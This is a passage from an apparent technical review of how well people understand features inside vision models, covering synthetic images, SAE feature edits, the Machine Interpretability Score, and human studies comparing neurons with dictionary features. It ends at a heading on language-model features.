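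The older methods may also have been at a disadvantage. In a separate measurement on 90 neurons, Görgün and colleagues found that images from MACO and the 2017 method activated their target neurons less, on average, than the 50 most activating photographs did. Since these images were meant to maximize activation, they are probably not the best the methods can produce.

Ratings can also be too low, as in 2020, when participants were neutral about synthetic images that did help them. Some developers still rely on their own impressions. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, made synthetic images for features inside Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model, and judged them by eye, explaining that the field has no accepted metric for human interpretability. The synthetic image for one feature showed coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right.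 The photographs and paintings that activated the feature had no object in common but shared a diagonal composition, which the developers say is hard to notice from the examples alone. Here the synthetic image may well add something to the dataset examples. A forward simulation could test this by asking people with and without the synthetic image which of two new pictures activates the feature more.

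### Editing one feature and rebuilding the picture

All the images so far show what a unit responds to by building a picture from scratch. Gu and colleagues start with a real photograph and change one feature in it. Their features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set. Write h for the model's activations at one place in the photograph, z for the feature's activation there, and w for the feature's direction. The edited activations are

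h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 2 doubles it. A decoder then turns the edited activations back into an image, and the viewer compares a version with less of the feature to one with more.

This addresses the old problem of telling whether a feature responds to an eye or a face. For one feature in a set of bird photographs, the most activating examples suggest pale tail feathers, but the feature could also concern the tail's position or whether the bird is flying. When the team increased the feature, the tail in the picture turned whiter.

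To test such explanations, the researchers had GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI language model that accepts images, judge which of two new photographs activates a feature more. No people took part. The vision model being explained represented the two photographs similarly overall, but the feature's activation differed sharply between them, so matching the general scene was of little use. The researchers tested 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and model, with five pairs of photographs per feature. The accuracies below are for features of DINOv3, a vision model, on ImageNet and on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs.

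| Explanation given to the evaluator | NABirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description based on top examples | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Top examples | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Top examples and reconstructions | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Top and weakly activating examples | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 76.2% |

On the bird photographs, adding reconstructions to the top examples raised accuracy by 1.9 points, while adding weakly activating photographs, which need no editing or decoding, raised it by 6.7. On ImageNet, the reconstructions lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and the weakly activating photographs raised it by 2.2. When the evaluator already had both kinds of photograph, adding reconstructions still raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and model, the exception being DINOv3 on ImageNet.

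The gains were larger on birds and cars than on ImageNet, which fits the method's purpose. Telling two similar birds apart may require knowing which property of the tail matters, while two ImageNet photographs usually differ in more obvious ways.

The reconstructions are not very accurate. Gu and colleagues fed the edited pictures back into the model and measured the feature again. For features of the kind in this test, the activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. A picture meant to show more of a feature therefore often activates the feature less, and a viewer cannot tell.

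How well people would do with these pictures is an open question. An evaluator like GPT-5.6-Terra can compare dozens of images without getting tired, and it may notice different details than people do. When Casper and colleagues gave their trigger questions to CLIP, an older model that matches images and text, it did worse than their participants and was less consistent.

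## An image-similarity measure in place of participants (2023 to 2024)

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing every unit of GoogLeNet on people would cost about 25,000 dollars, so researchers looked for a program that could replace the participants. The most successful one measures how similar pictures look. It predicts which units people will find easy almost as well as the noise in the human data allows, which raises doubts about how much people need to understand to do well in the task.

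### A first attempt with LPIPS

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) used image models to evaluate image models, much as other researchers were using language models to evaluate written explanations. Its program uses LPIPS, an established measure of perceptual difference, to compare images. LPIPS feeds two images into a network trained to label photographs and compares the activations they produce in several layers. For each query image, the program finds the most similar of the nine strongly activating references, ignoring the weakly activating ones. It then picks the query image with the closer match.

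The team gave the program the same query images that participants had seen in the 2023 study and checked whether its choices matched theirs. In the early layers of ResNet-50, agreement reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was weaker in later layers, where units tend to respond to objects and their parts.

Klindt and colleagues then used an even simpler measure, the average similarity among the five images that activate a unit most, to test whether combinations of units are easier to understand than single units. Combinations scored higher on this measure, and the program also predicted their activations better. The improvement was largest when the program compared only the average colour of the images. The team inspected some examples themselves but otherwise relied on the program for this comparison, and the network was trained on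 small images with only ten labels.

### The Machine Interpretability Score

In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced LPIPS with a newer measure, DreamSim, and used both sets of references. DreamSim uses several vision networks to turn each image into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. DreamSim's developers had adjusted the networks to match people's judgements of which images look alike.

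Write E⁺ for the nine strongly activating references, E⁻ for the nine weakly activating ones, and q⁺ and q⁻ for the strongly and weakly activating query images. The program first compares a query image q with every reference e in a set E and takes the average:

s(q, E) = average of f(q, e) over the nine references in E

where f is the DreamSim similarity. For each query image, it then subtracts the similarity to the weakly activating set from the similarity to the strongly activating set:

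Δ⁺ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ⁻ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

If Δ⁺ is larger than Δ⁻, the program favours the correct image. To turn the gap between them into a probability of choosing correctly, it uses the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which equals 0.5 when x is 0 and approaches 1 as x grows:

p = σ(α(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻))

The number α controls how quickly the probability rises. The Machine Interpretability Score of a unit is the average of p over 20 trials with different query images.

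Suppose a unit's strongly activating reference images show volcanoes and its weakly activating ones show printed text. One query image shows another volcano and the other shows a bowl of soup. The similarities in this table are invented.

| Query image | Similarity to volcano references | Similarity to text references | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Soup | 0.32 | 0.37 | −0.05 |

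The gap is 0.25 − (−0.05) = 0.30. The paper gives α as 0.16, and multiplying the gap by it yields σ(0.048) = 0.51, barely above chance. The printed formula can't produce a high score, because cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the gap is at most 4, and σ(0.16 × 4) is only 0.65. Yet the paper reports average scores of 0.99 for some groups of units. The team most likely divided by 0.16, although the paper doesn't mention this. In the example, dividing gives σ(0.30/0.16) = 0.87, and a gap of about 0.74 would give 0.99.

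The team chose α by fitting the scores to human results for 5% of the units. Because α is the only adjustable number, the team had little opportunity to tune the measure to the data.

The two sets of references count equally. If the volcano query resembled both sets to the same degree, but the soup was 0.30 closer to the text references, the gap would again be 0.30 and the probability 0.87. The program can therefore succeed by elimination, as some participants did in 2020.

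### How closely the program matches people

Across the units in the 2023 dataset, the program's scores correlate with people's scores at 0.80. Even a perfect measure would not reach 1, because each human score comes from only about 30 answers. The team estimated the highest correlation one could expect at 0.82 by simulating random answers for each unit. Squaring both figures gives 0.64 and 0.67, so the program accounts for about 95% of the variation that any measure could predict. In an earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the team sorted the units into 20 groups by machine score, which averages out much of the noise. The groups' machine and human scores correlated at 0.99.

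This is a big improvement on the simple properties of units that the team had tried in 2023, which had predicted little.

The correlation between averages for whole networks is higher, at 0.98, but less informative. It covers 14 experimental conditions, because two of the nine networks appear in several settings. People scored close to 80% on all nine networks in the easy task, so much of the variation between conditions probably comes from the harder versions. LPIPS and an older measure called DISTS reach 0.98 and 0.99 on this comparison, although their correlations for single units are only about 0.5 and 0.7.

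Zimmermann and colleagues also made predictions before collecting any answers. They took the 42 units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest in each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, choosing only from units that nobody had tested on people. The high group averaged 0.99 in both networks. The low group averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. They then gave the task to 236 participants on Mechanical Turk.

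Participants' scores were close to the predictions. Compared with randomly chosen units, participants did significantly better on the high group and significantly worse on the low group. The correlation for single units was 0.85, though choosing units from the two extremes makes a high correlation more likely than random sampling would. More usefully, the program found units on which attentive people do little better than guess, and it did so without any human answers about those units.

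### What 835 networks showed

The team then scored almost every unit in 835 networks, more than 70 million units. They left out the first and last layers and any units whose activation never changes. On average, scoring a network took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

They estimate that the same work with participants would cost over a billion dollars, which is consistent with the 2023 study's cost of about 16 dollars per unit. Their figure for GoogLeNet works out to less than 4 dollars per unit, which would make the total about 250 million dollars, still too expensive to be practical.

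The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. The best units scored about 0.95 in most networks, so the differences between networks came mainly from their worst units. In the networks with the widest spread, a separate cluster of units scored just above 0.5, which means their reference images hardly helped the program.

More accurate networks tended to have lower scores. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average score is −0.54 in the paper's chart and −0.50 in its text, so accuracy accounts for 25% to 29% of the variation in scores. The 2023 study had found no such relation with photographs, but it tested only nine networks, too few to reliably detect a correlation of this size. Colin and colleagues later compared six networks using two other tests on people and also found no significant correlation, though their coefficients for ImageNet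 accuracy, −0.48 and −0.60, were about as large as those for the 835 networks.

More accurate networks also tend to differ in design and training data, so accuracy itself may not cause their lower scores. Many of the 835 networks are variants of one another, so they provide less independent evidence than 835 unrelated networks would.

Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, and scored its units after each one. The average score rose to about 0.93 after the first epoch, then declined while accuracy kept improving. The network's design and data stayed the same throughout, so they can't explain the decline. The researchers suggest that the network first learns colours and simple shapes, then later replaces them with more complex features. They suggest the early features are easy to recognize and already somewhat useful, since a lot of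 blue in an image makes a fish more likely.

Units in wider layers also scored higher, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. But this trend is based on the averages of five groups of layers, and wide layers may differ from narrow ones in other ways, such as depth.

Features from sparse autoencoders scored about the same as the original units in one GoogLeNet layer, where the units averaged 0.91. In a ResNet-50 layer, the features averaged as much as 0.92, compared with 0.85 for the units.

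All of these are predictions of how well people would do, and the human data behind them come from only nine networks. The program could be less accurate for networks with different designs.

### Understanding or visual matching

The program uses a unit's activations only to select the pictures, and then measures which query image looks more like each set. It does not identify what activates the unit, which in the volcano example could be the slope, the smoke or the crater. If this measure is enough to predict people's scores almost perfectly, a high human score may show only that the unit's most activating photographs look alike and differ from the least activating ones. A participant could get such a score by choosing the picture that looks most like those on the right. Participants in 2020 had named cues of this kind, such as colours.

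Other results fit this reading. When the team gave the program feature visualizations instead of photographs as references, the networks' scores fell to between roughly 0.55 and 0.70 and correlated with people's scores at 0.95. Feature visualizations may help people less in this task simply because they look less like the query photographs. Visual matching would also explain why photographs lost their lead in the covered-patch task, where overall resemblance to the references helps little.

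Units in the untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance because their random weights made them depend heavily on colour. Someone who notices that a unit's reference images are all blue has learned something true about that unit, even though the network has not been trained. An above-chance score is therefore not evidence that a unit represents a meaningful feature.

However, people's scores may rise and fall with DreamSim's even if people reach their answers differently, by using concepts. Someone who sees nine photographs of dogs may think "dogs" and look for another dog. DreamSim will probably also rate photographs of dogs as similar, so both will do well. If a unit's references have nothing obvious in common, the person can't form a concept and DreamSim won't rate the images as consistently similar, so both will do badly.

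DreamSim may count two pictures as similar because they show the same kind of thing, since its networks were first trained with caption-based methods such as CLIP's. LPIPS and DISTS, which use older networks trained only on ImageNet labels, predict people's scores for single units less well. One possible explanation is that people respond to what the pictures show as well as to their colours and textures. But DreamSim also predicts plain judgements of similarity better than the other two, so its advantage on single units doesn't confirm this explanation.

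The strongest correlations are also between averages, and a person and a program can both get 16 of 20 trials right while making different mistakes. Klindt and colleagues compared individual choices, but they used the weaker LPIPS measure and found only moderate agreement. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could use trials in which appearance and concept suggest different answers. If the references show brown dogs on sofas, for example, the query images could be a white dog in snow and a brown cat on a sofa. A participant who thinks "dogs" would choose the white dog, and one who goes by overall appearance would choose the brown cat.

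Polysemantic units offer another test. If five references show cats and four show cars, a query image of a cat closely resembles only five of the nine, which lowers the average similarity. A person who notices the two groups might still find the trial easy. If there were many such units and people recognized the groups, people would beat the program on them and the correlation would be lower than it is. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes separate measures of how clear the common theme of a set of examples is and whether the set has several distinct meanings, and compares both with people's judgements.

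The distinction matters most if developers start training networks to score well. Zimmermann and colleagues hope the measure will make such training possible, but warn that the training could produce networks that have excellent scores and are still hard to understand. A unit's score depends only on the 200 photographs that activate it most and the 200 that activate it least. Training could make those 400 photographs easy to tell apart while leaving the unit's response to all other photographs as hard to predict as before.

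## Features from sparse autoencoders and a flaw in the earlier test (2024 to 2026)

A unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars has no single theme, so no set of pictures can show clearly what activates it. Researchers so look for features, each of which is a combination of units meant to represent one thing. Since 2024, several teams have compared features with single neurons, and people have generally found the features easier to understand. One of these teams also found that participants in the 2020 task can sometimes choose correctly without knowing what activates the unit.

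### Why one unit responds to several things

Suppose a layer has only two units, but the network needs to represent cats, water and cars. A cat could raise the first unit by 1, water could raise the second by 1, and a car could raise both by 0.7. Written as pairs of activations, that gives

cat = (1, 0), water = (0, 1), car = (0.7, 0.7)

Both units are now polysemantic. Three features share them, an arrangement called superposition. The first unit responds to cats and cars, so its dataset examples are a mixture of the two. But anyone who reads both units together can tell the three features apart, because each has its own direction in activation space.

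A drawback of this arrangement is that a photograph with a small cat and a little water, each at a strength of 0.7, also produces (0.7, 0.7), the same values as a car. This confusion does little harm if such combinations are rare, and they often are, because a photograph usually contains only a few of the many things a network can recognize.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) relies on this rarity. Its training favours explanations that use few features, so it tends to represent (0.7, 0.7) as a car alone rather than as a cat and water together.

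Write x for a model's activations at one place in an image, z for the strengths of the features there, and x̂ for the SAE's reconstruction of x. In a common version, the SAE computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder matrix W_enc gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder matrix W_dec holds one direction per feature, and the reconstruction adds up the directions of the k remaining features, each multiplied by its score. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset b to minimize the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², without anyone specifying what any feature should mean.

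Colin and colleagues trained SAEs of this kind on six vision models for their 2026 study. For most of them, the SAE rewrote 768 activations as a sum of 38 features from a set of 7,680.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that an SAE can satisfy all the usual mathematical conditions without matching human perception, so people may not recognize its features. The reconstructions from the six SAEs also captured only 71% to 90% of the variation in the activations. When Colin and colleagues retrained each SAE from a different random start, between 50% and 84% of the original features had a reasonably similar counterpart in the new set, so some features evidently depend on the training run as well as on the model.

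### Neurons against dictionary features

In *Local vs distributed representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran the first large human-subject comparison of neurons and features. A revised version appeared in a journal as *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2026). The features came from non-negative matrix factorization. Like the newer SAE, this method is a form of dictionary learning, which describes activations as sums of directions from a learned set.

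The team took 80 neurons from ResNet-50, most of them units from the 2023 study. For each neuron, they collected the 300 photographs that activated it most and recorded the activations of the neuron's whole layer in a table A. They then approximated this table as

A ≈ UV

where V contains ten directions, U contains the strength of each direction in each photograph, and neither contains negative numbers. Of the ten directions, they kept the one that was most often the strongest. If a neuron responds to cats, foxes and cars, and most of the 300 photographs show cats, the chosen direction will probably stand for cats.

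Participants did the 2020 task with nine strongly and nine weakly activating photographs as references. Each person judged either 40 neurons or 40 dictionary features. The team recruited 560 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and analysed the answers of the 393 who passed the practice and attention checks.

The three experiments used different images. In Experiment II, the team tried to find weakly activating photographs with the same ImageNet labels as the strongly activating ones, so that participants couldn't answer just by telling monkeys from fish. When they couldn't, they used photographs from the same broader category. In Experiment III, they also replaced four of the nine photographs on each side with synthetic images made by MACO. The margins in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

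| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| I: photographs | 78.8 ± 1.5% | 83.5 ± 1.4% |
| II: photographs with similar labels | 76.2 ± 1.6% | 85.1 ± 1.4% |
| III: as in II, with four synthetic images per side | 74.1 ± 1.7% | 80.0 ± 1.6% |

People did significantly better with dictionary features in all three experiments, and the advantage grew towards the end of the network. In the last of ResNet-50's four blocks, it was 8 points in Experiment I, 17 in Experiment II and 19 in Experiment III.

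The result of Experiment I is the least secure (p = .04). When the team also chose the direction that was most often the strongest across 2,900 photographs instead of 300, people scored 81%, which was not significantly better than with neurons. The other two experiments make the advantage much more credible, but its size depends on how researchers pick the feature.

Participants did significantly worse in Experiment III, where four synthetic images replaced four photographs, than in Experiment II, even though MACO is a newer method than the one used in 2020 and 2021. The drop may come from having fewer photographs rather than from confusion caused by the synthetic images, but either way the synthetic images helped participants less than the photographs they replaced.

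The comparison between neurons and features is also uneven. The factorization finds patterns that recur across the 300 photographs, and the team kept the most common one, so the photographs that illustrate it are likely to resemble each other. Work on the Machine Interpretability Score had shown that such resemblance predicts people's scores very well. A dictionary feature may also be easier because it covers only part of what the neuron does. For example, the cat feature doesn't cover the neuron's responses to foxes and cars, which fall to other features.

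Colin and colleagues call their measure visual coherence and say it is only a loose proxy for understanding, because people can group pictures correctly without knowing what connects them.

They also measured how much the network relies on each kind of component by setting a neuron or a feature to zero and recording how far the network's score for its label fell. The score fell further for features than for neurons in every block except the first. This is a useful check that the features matter to the network's output, though some of the difference is expected because a feature usually involves many neurons at once.

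### Ratings from people outside the field

Two other studies had similar results. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, were less interpretable than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Principal components need not be sparse, so part of the gain in interpretability may come simply from combining neurons.

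*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tested SAE features in every layer of a vision transformer. The researchers rated sets of pictures as interpretable (1), maybe interpretable (0.5) or not interpretable (0), without knowing whether a set came from a feature or a neuron. To guard against their own bias, they also asked 16 people from outside the field to rate pictures. Both groups rated features as more interpretable than neurons in every layer. Ratings were lowest in the middle layers, where some features responded to things like the gap between two objects or a vanishing point.

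The participants gave ratings but made no predictions, and one of the paper's examples shows why this matters. A feature in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners, and most people would probably call it interpretable as soon as they saw its pictures. But a vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of square patches, and this feature activates only if the corner fits well inside one patch. Somebody who had learned only that the feature responds to L-shaped corners would wrongly predict that it activates when a corner falls across several patches.

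### Answering by elimination

Experiment II was meant to stop participants from ruling out a query image because it resembled the weakly activating references, as some had done in 2020. In an example from the 2026 paper, one of the weakly activating photographs and one of the query images both show corn. The participant can rule out the corn image and choose the other, even if the nine strongly activating photographs have nothing obvious in common.

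Colin and colleagues measured how much this helps people. They reused trials from the 2023 study but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, around 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs contain little or no information about what activates the unit, so participants should have scored 50% if the task measured only whether they understood that.

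The 62 participants tested on units from ResNet-50 answered correctly in 60.0% of 2,480 trials (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). The 46 tested on units from ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, answered correctly in 53.6% of 1,840 trials (51.3% to 55.9%). Both scores are significantly above chance, and they differ by more than six percentage points. Raw scores are therefore inflated more for some networks than for others.

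Colin and colleagues then returned to the original scores of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. They subtracted the new baselines and concluded that the ranking reverses. The share of the available improvement gives a different result:

ResNet-50: (0.83 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.575

ViT-B/32: (0.80 − 0.536)/(1 − 0.536) = 0.569

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83% | 80% |
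| Score with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Share of available improvement | 57.5% | 56.9% |

By this measure, the strongly activating photographs helped people equally with both networks. People's scores rose by fewer points with ResNet-50 only because they were already closer to 100%.

The reversal is uncertain even when each network's baseline is subtracted from its score. *Local vs distributed representations* gives a margin of error of about 2 points for the original ResNet-50 score. If the ViT-B/32 score has a similar margin, the 3.4-point gap between the two differences has a margin of about 4 points, so the evidence doesn't support ranking either network above the other. The general criticism still holds, because nobody could have known without the control experiment that the baselines were so far apart.

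The control may also understate how well people can do by elimination. Participants still saw nine photographs on the right, and the instructions told them that these had something in common. Anyone who tried to match a query image to them was misled.

Elimination does involve some knowledge of the unit. A person who rules out corn has correctly learned that the unit doesn't respond to it, but neither do a great many other units, and knowing this won't help them choose between two photographs that contain no corn.

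### What happens to the earlier results

The control covered only two networks, so the baseline for GoogLeNet in the 2020 task is unknown. If it was also 60%, the photographs in Experiment I of that study provided 80% of the possible improvement instead of 84%. With the same baseline, the share for the 2023 study, where people scored about 80% on every network, would fall from 60% to 50%. These corrections are moderate, and most of what people achieved in the easy task depended on the strongly activating images.

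Elimination could also have exaggerated the advantage of photographs over synthetic images. In the 2020 study, when the strongly activating references were synthetic, the weakly activating ones were too. A query photograph of corn is probably easier to match to another photograph of corn than to a synthetic pattern, so participants who saw photographs may have had more chances to eliminate the wrong answer.

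But in 2020, photographs also helped participants more than feature visualizations did when they saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, so they could not have answered by elimination. The flaw doesn't affect this comparison, so photographs still rank higher, though their 19-point lead with eighteen reference images may be partly due to elimination.

The flaw does not affect the 2021 covered-patch experiment either, because that experiment used no weakly activating references. It does affect the Machine Interpretability Score, which gives both sets of references equal weight.

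If neurons and dictionary features differed only in how easily people could rule out the wrong image, matching the labels should have shrunk the gap between them. The gap instead grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points, although the change was not significant. Colin and colleagues consider the matching only partly successful, because they had to use very broad categories for many units.

### Clicking where a feature activates

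In their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images, which participants could make by elimination, with two tasks. In one, participants click on the part of a new photograph where they think a feature activates, which measures what the team calls localizability. In the other, they describe the feature in words, which measures what the team calls semanticity.

Both tasks begin by showing the participant the same explanation, which consists of one synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and a heatmap for each photograph. The heatmaps come from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image many times and gives each pixel a high value if the feature tends to stay active when that pixel is visible. RISE also produces a heatmap for the new photograph, which is hidden from the participant and used to score the click.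 To click well, the participant must therefore predict roughly which parts of the photograph the activation depends on, as in the covered-patch task.

To score a click, the team first finds p, the share of the photograph's pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than the value at the click. They also find m, the same share for the average heatmap value. The score s is then

s = 0.5 · p/m, if p is less than m

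s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

Suppose a feature responds to birds' tails, and the average heatmap value in a photograph is higher than the value at 70% of the pixels, so m = 0.70. A participant clicks near the tail, on a pixel that ranks above 94% of the others. That click scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.30 = 0.90. A click on the sky at the 35th percentile would score 0.5 × 0.35/0.70 = 0.25.

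Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance, but it is the score for clicking on a pixel of average value, not the average score for clicking at random. In the bird photograph, 70% of random clicks would land below the average value and score 0.25 on average, and the other 30% would average 0.75, giving an overall average of 0.40. Random clicks score even lower on photographs where the feature is concentrated in a smaller area.

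The larger problem is that people rarely click at random. Colin and colleagues chose features that matter for recognizing what a photograph shows, so many of them probably activate on the main object. Someone who ignored the explanation and clicked on that object, such as a bird, might do quite well. Colin and colleagues report no group that clicked without an explanation, so it's unclear how much the explanation contributed to any score. The score people would get without an explanation could also differ between models, which is the fault the control experiment found in the older task.

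### Describing a feature

In the description task, participants write a short phrase and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The team scores the phrases in two ways.

Plausibility measures how well a description fits the pictures. The team cuts a small square from each of the nine photographs, around the peak of its heatmap, and uses CLIP to compare the squares with the description. Scores range from about 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with the wrong feature average 0.19. Cropping favours more precise descriptions. In the paper's example, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both score 0.312 on whole photographs, but 0.261 and 0.29 on the squares.

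Agreement measures how similarly different people describe a feature. A language model turns each description into a vector, and the score is the average similarity between the vectors of all pairs of participants.

Neither score tests whether the description is true of the feature. If a feature responds to the curve of a bird's beak, most people may well write "beak", which will fit the pictures. Both scores would be high, even though the feature might also respond to a banana and ignore a straight beak. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that plausibility is a proxy, since the vision models provide no reliable way to check a description.

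### Six vision models

The team tested six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B are supervised models, trained on labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on broad tasks and then adapt to many uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from unlabelled images, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions.

To choose comparable features, the researchers used the same 559 photographs for every model and picked the three features that contributed most to the model's classification of each photograph. This gave 545 to 1,305 different features per model, nearly 6,000 in total, all from the end of each network. In a pilot, they had found that testing more features improved the estimate for a model faster than collecting more answers per feature. The scores are therefore much more reliable for whole models than for single features.

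About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers roughly 13,400 answers from the 377 who passed the quality checks. The table gives medians for each model, except for confidence, which is an average. The second column shows the same clicks scored with heatmaps from HSIC, a different method.

| Model | Clicks (RISE) | Clicks (HSIC) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
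| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored lower than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on clicks, plausibility and agreement. The ranking of the models was also similar on both tasks, although people pointed in one and wrote in the other. Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less interpretable than supervised ones.

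That conclusion depends heavily on a single supervised model, ViT-B. ViT-S did about as well as CLIP and DINOv3 on clicks, and worse than both with the HSIC heatmaps. ViT-B still ranked first with HSIC, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. Testing another supervised model of the same size could easily change the conclusion.

The study also can't show what the synthetic images contributed, because every participant saw them together with the photographs and heatmaps. People may have relied entirely on the heatmaps, which mark the important part of each photograph. To find out, the team would have to leave out one component at a time.

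### Compact features and broad categories

People did better on models whose features activate in small, confined areas. For each heatmap, Colin and colleagues measured this locality as

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂)/(√n − 1)

where n is the number of pixels, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the heatmap values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If an image had four pixels with equal values of 1, H would be (2 − 4/2)/(2 − 1) = 0. If one pixel had the value 1 and the rest were zero, H would be (2 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 1.

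Across models, average locality had a rank correlation of 0.91 with click score, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. Consistent with these correlations, DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, had a click score more than eight points higher than DINOv2's.

The correlation with plausibility may partly result from using small squares around the heatmap's peak. A square shows most of what a compact feature responds to but only a fragment of what a diffuse one responds to, so even a perfect description of a diffuse feature may fit the squares poorly. Agreement doesn't depend on the squares, so it is better evidence.

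People also did better on models that group things into broad categories the way people do. Most people would consider a buffalo more similar to a spider than to grass, for example, because both are animals. A model's agreement with such judgements in the THINGS dataset correlated with the three scores at 0.84 to 0.85. In a second dataset, the correlations were between 0.6 and 0.71 and not significant. Agreement with finer judgements, such as how alike two species of butterfly are, had no clear relation to the scores.

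All these correlations are based on six models, so one unusual model can change them a lot. With so few points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant. The team tested around thirty correlations, so one or two would probably be significant by chance.

The small number of models matters even more for the claim that interpretability is unrelated to capability. The correlation between plausibility and accuracy at dividing an image into objects and regions was −0.77. Colin and colleagues count this as no correlation because it isn't significant (p = .072), but it might also appear if more capable models were harder to understand, and six models are too few to tell.

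### Confidence without accuracy

Of the six models, DINOv2 had the highest participant confidence, 3.68 out of 5. It also had the lowest click score and the lowest agreement, and only SigLIP had lower plausibility. Participants felt fairly sure of their descriptions of DINOv2's features, but they described the same features differently from one another.

DINOv2's top average confidence means little by itself, because the models' averages ranged only from 3.38 to 3.68. More importantly, confidence didn't fall along with the other scores, and it correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). In 2023, people's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy with synthetic references but a good one with photographs. Here participants saw both kinds of image, plus heatmaps, and still couldn't reliably tell which features they had understood.

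This is a practical problem for anyone who chooses a model because its features seem clear. Colin and colleagues note that other researchers have treated DINOv2 as a reference for interpretable representations.

### Naming a feature and predicting it

Participants in the earlier experiments had to predict how strongly a new image would activate a feature, but the new tasks leave this out. Chiaburu and colleagues tested it in a small survey that began with 21 participants and has results for 16. Participants first studied images that activate an SAE feature and wrote down what it seemed to respond to. They then predicted its activation in different parts of new images, on a scale from 0 to 2. A language model, Gemma, did the same with written captions instead of images.

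The survey covered only two features. Most participants correctly identified them as "branches" and "water". The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual activations, where 1 would be perfect, with the standard deviation across participants.

| Feature | Participants | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Water | 0.63 ± 0.31 | 0.88 |

A correlation of 0.51 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in activation, and 0.63 for about two fifths, so people who had found the right word still failed to predict most of the variation. Participants' accuracy also varied widely, especially for water, although most had written much the same thing.

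More precise descriptions seemed to help. In 6 of the 20 new images, the feature didn't activate at all. The seven participants who recognized all or nearly all of these cases had written more detailed descriptions than the others.

Across the other 14 images, people's scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Chiaburu and colleagues take this as support for using the language model in place of people, but the interval is too wide to tell how good a substitute the model is.

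The two features were probably also easier than most. Chiaburu and colleagues used Gemma to score up to 200 features for each of 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and dataset. The average correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, well below Gemma's results for branches and water, even though every SAE reconstructed the activations accurately.

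## Written explanations of language model features (2023 to 2026)

In research on language models, the explanation of a neuron or SAE feature is often only a name, such as "words for round shapes". A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each feature has a separate activation for every token, so its dataset examples are passages with the activating tokens highlighted. Researchers usually check a description by giving it to another language model, and only a handful of small studies have used people.

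### Simulating a neuron from its description

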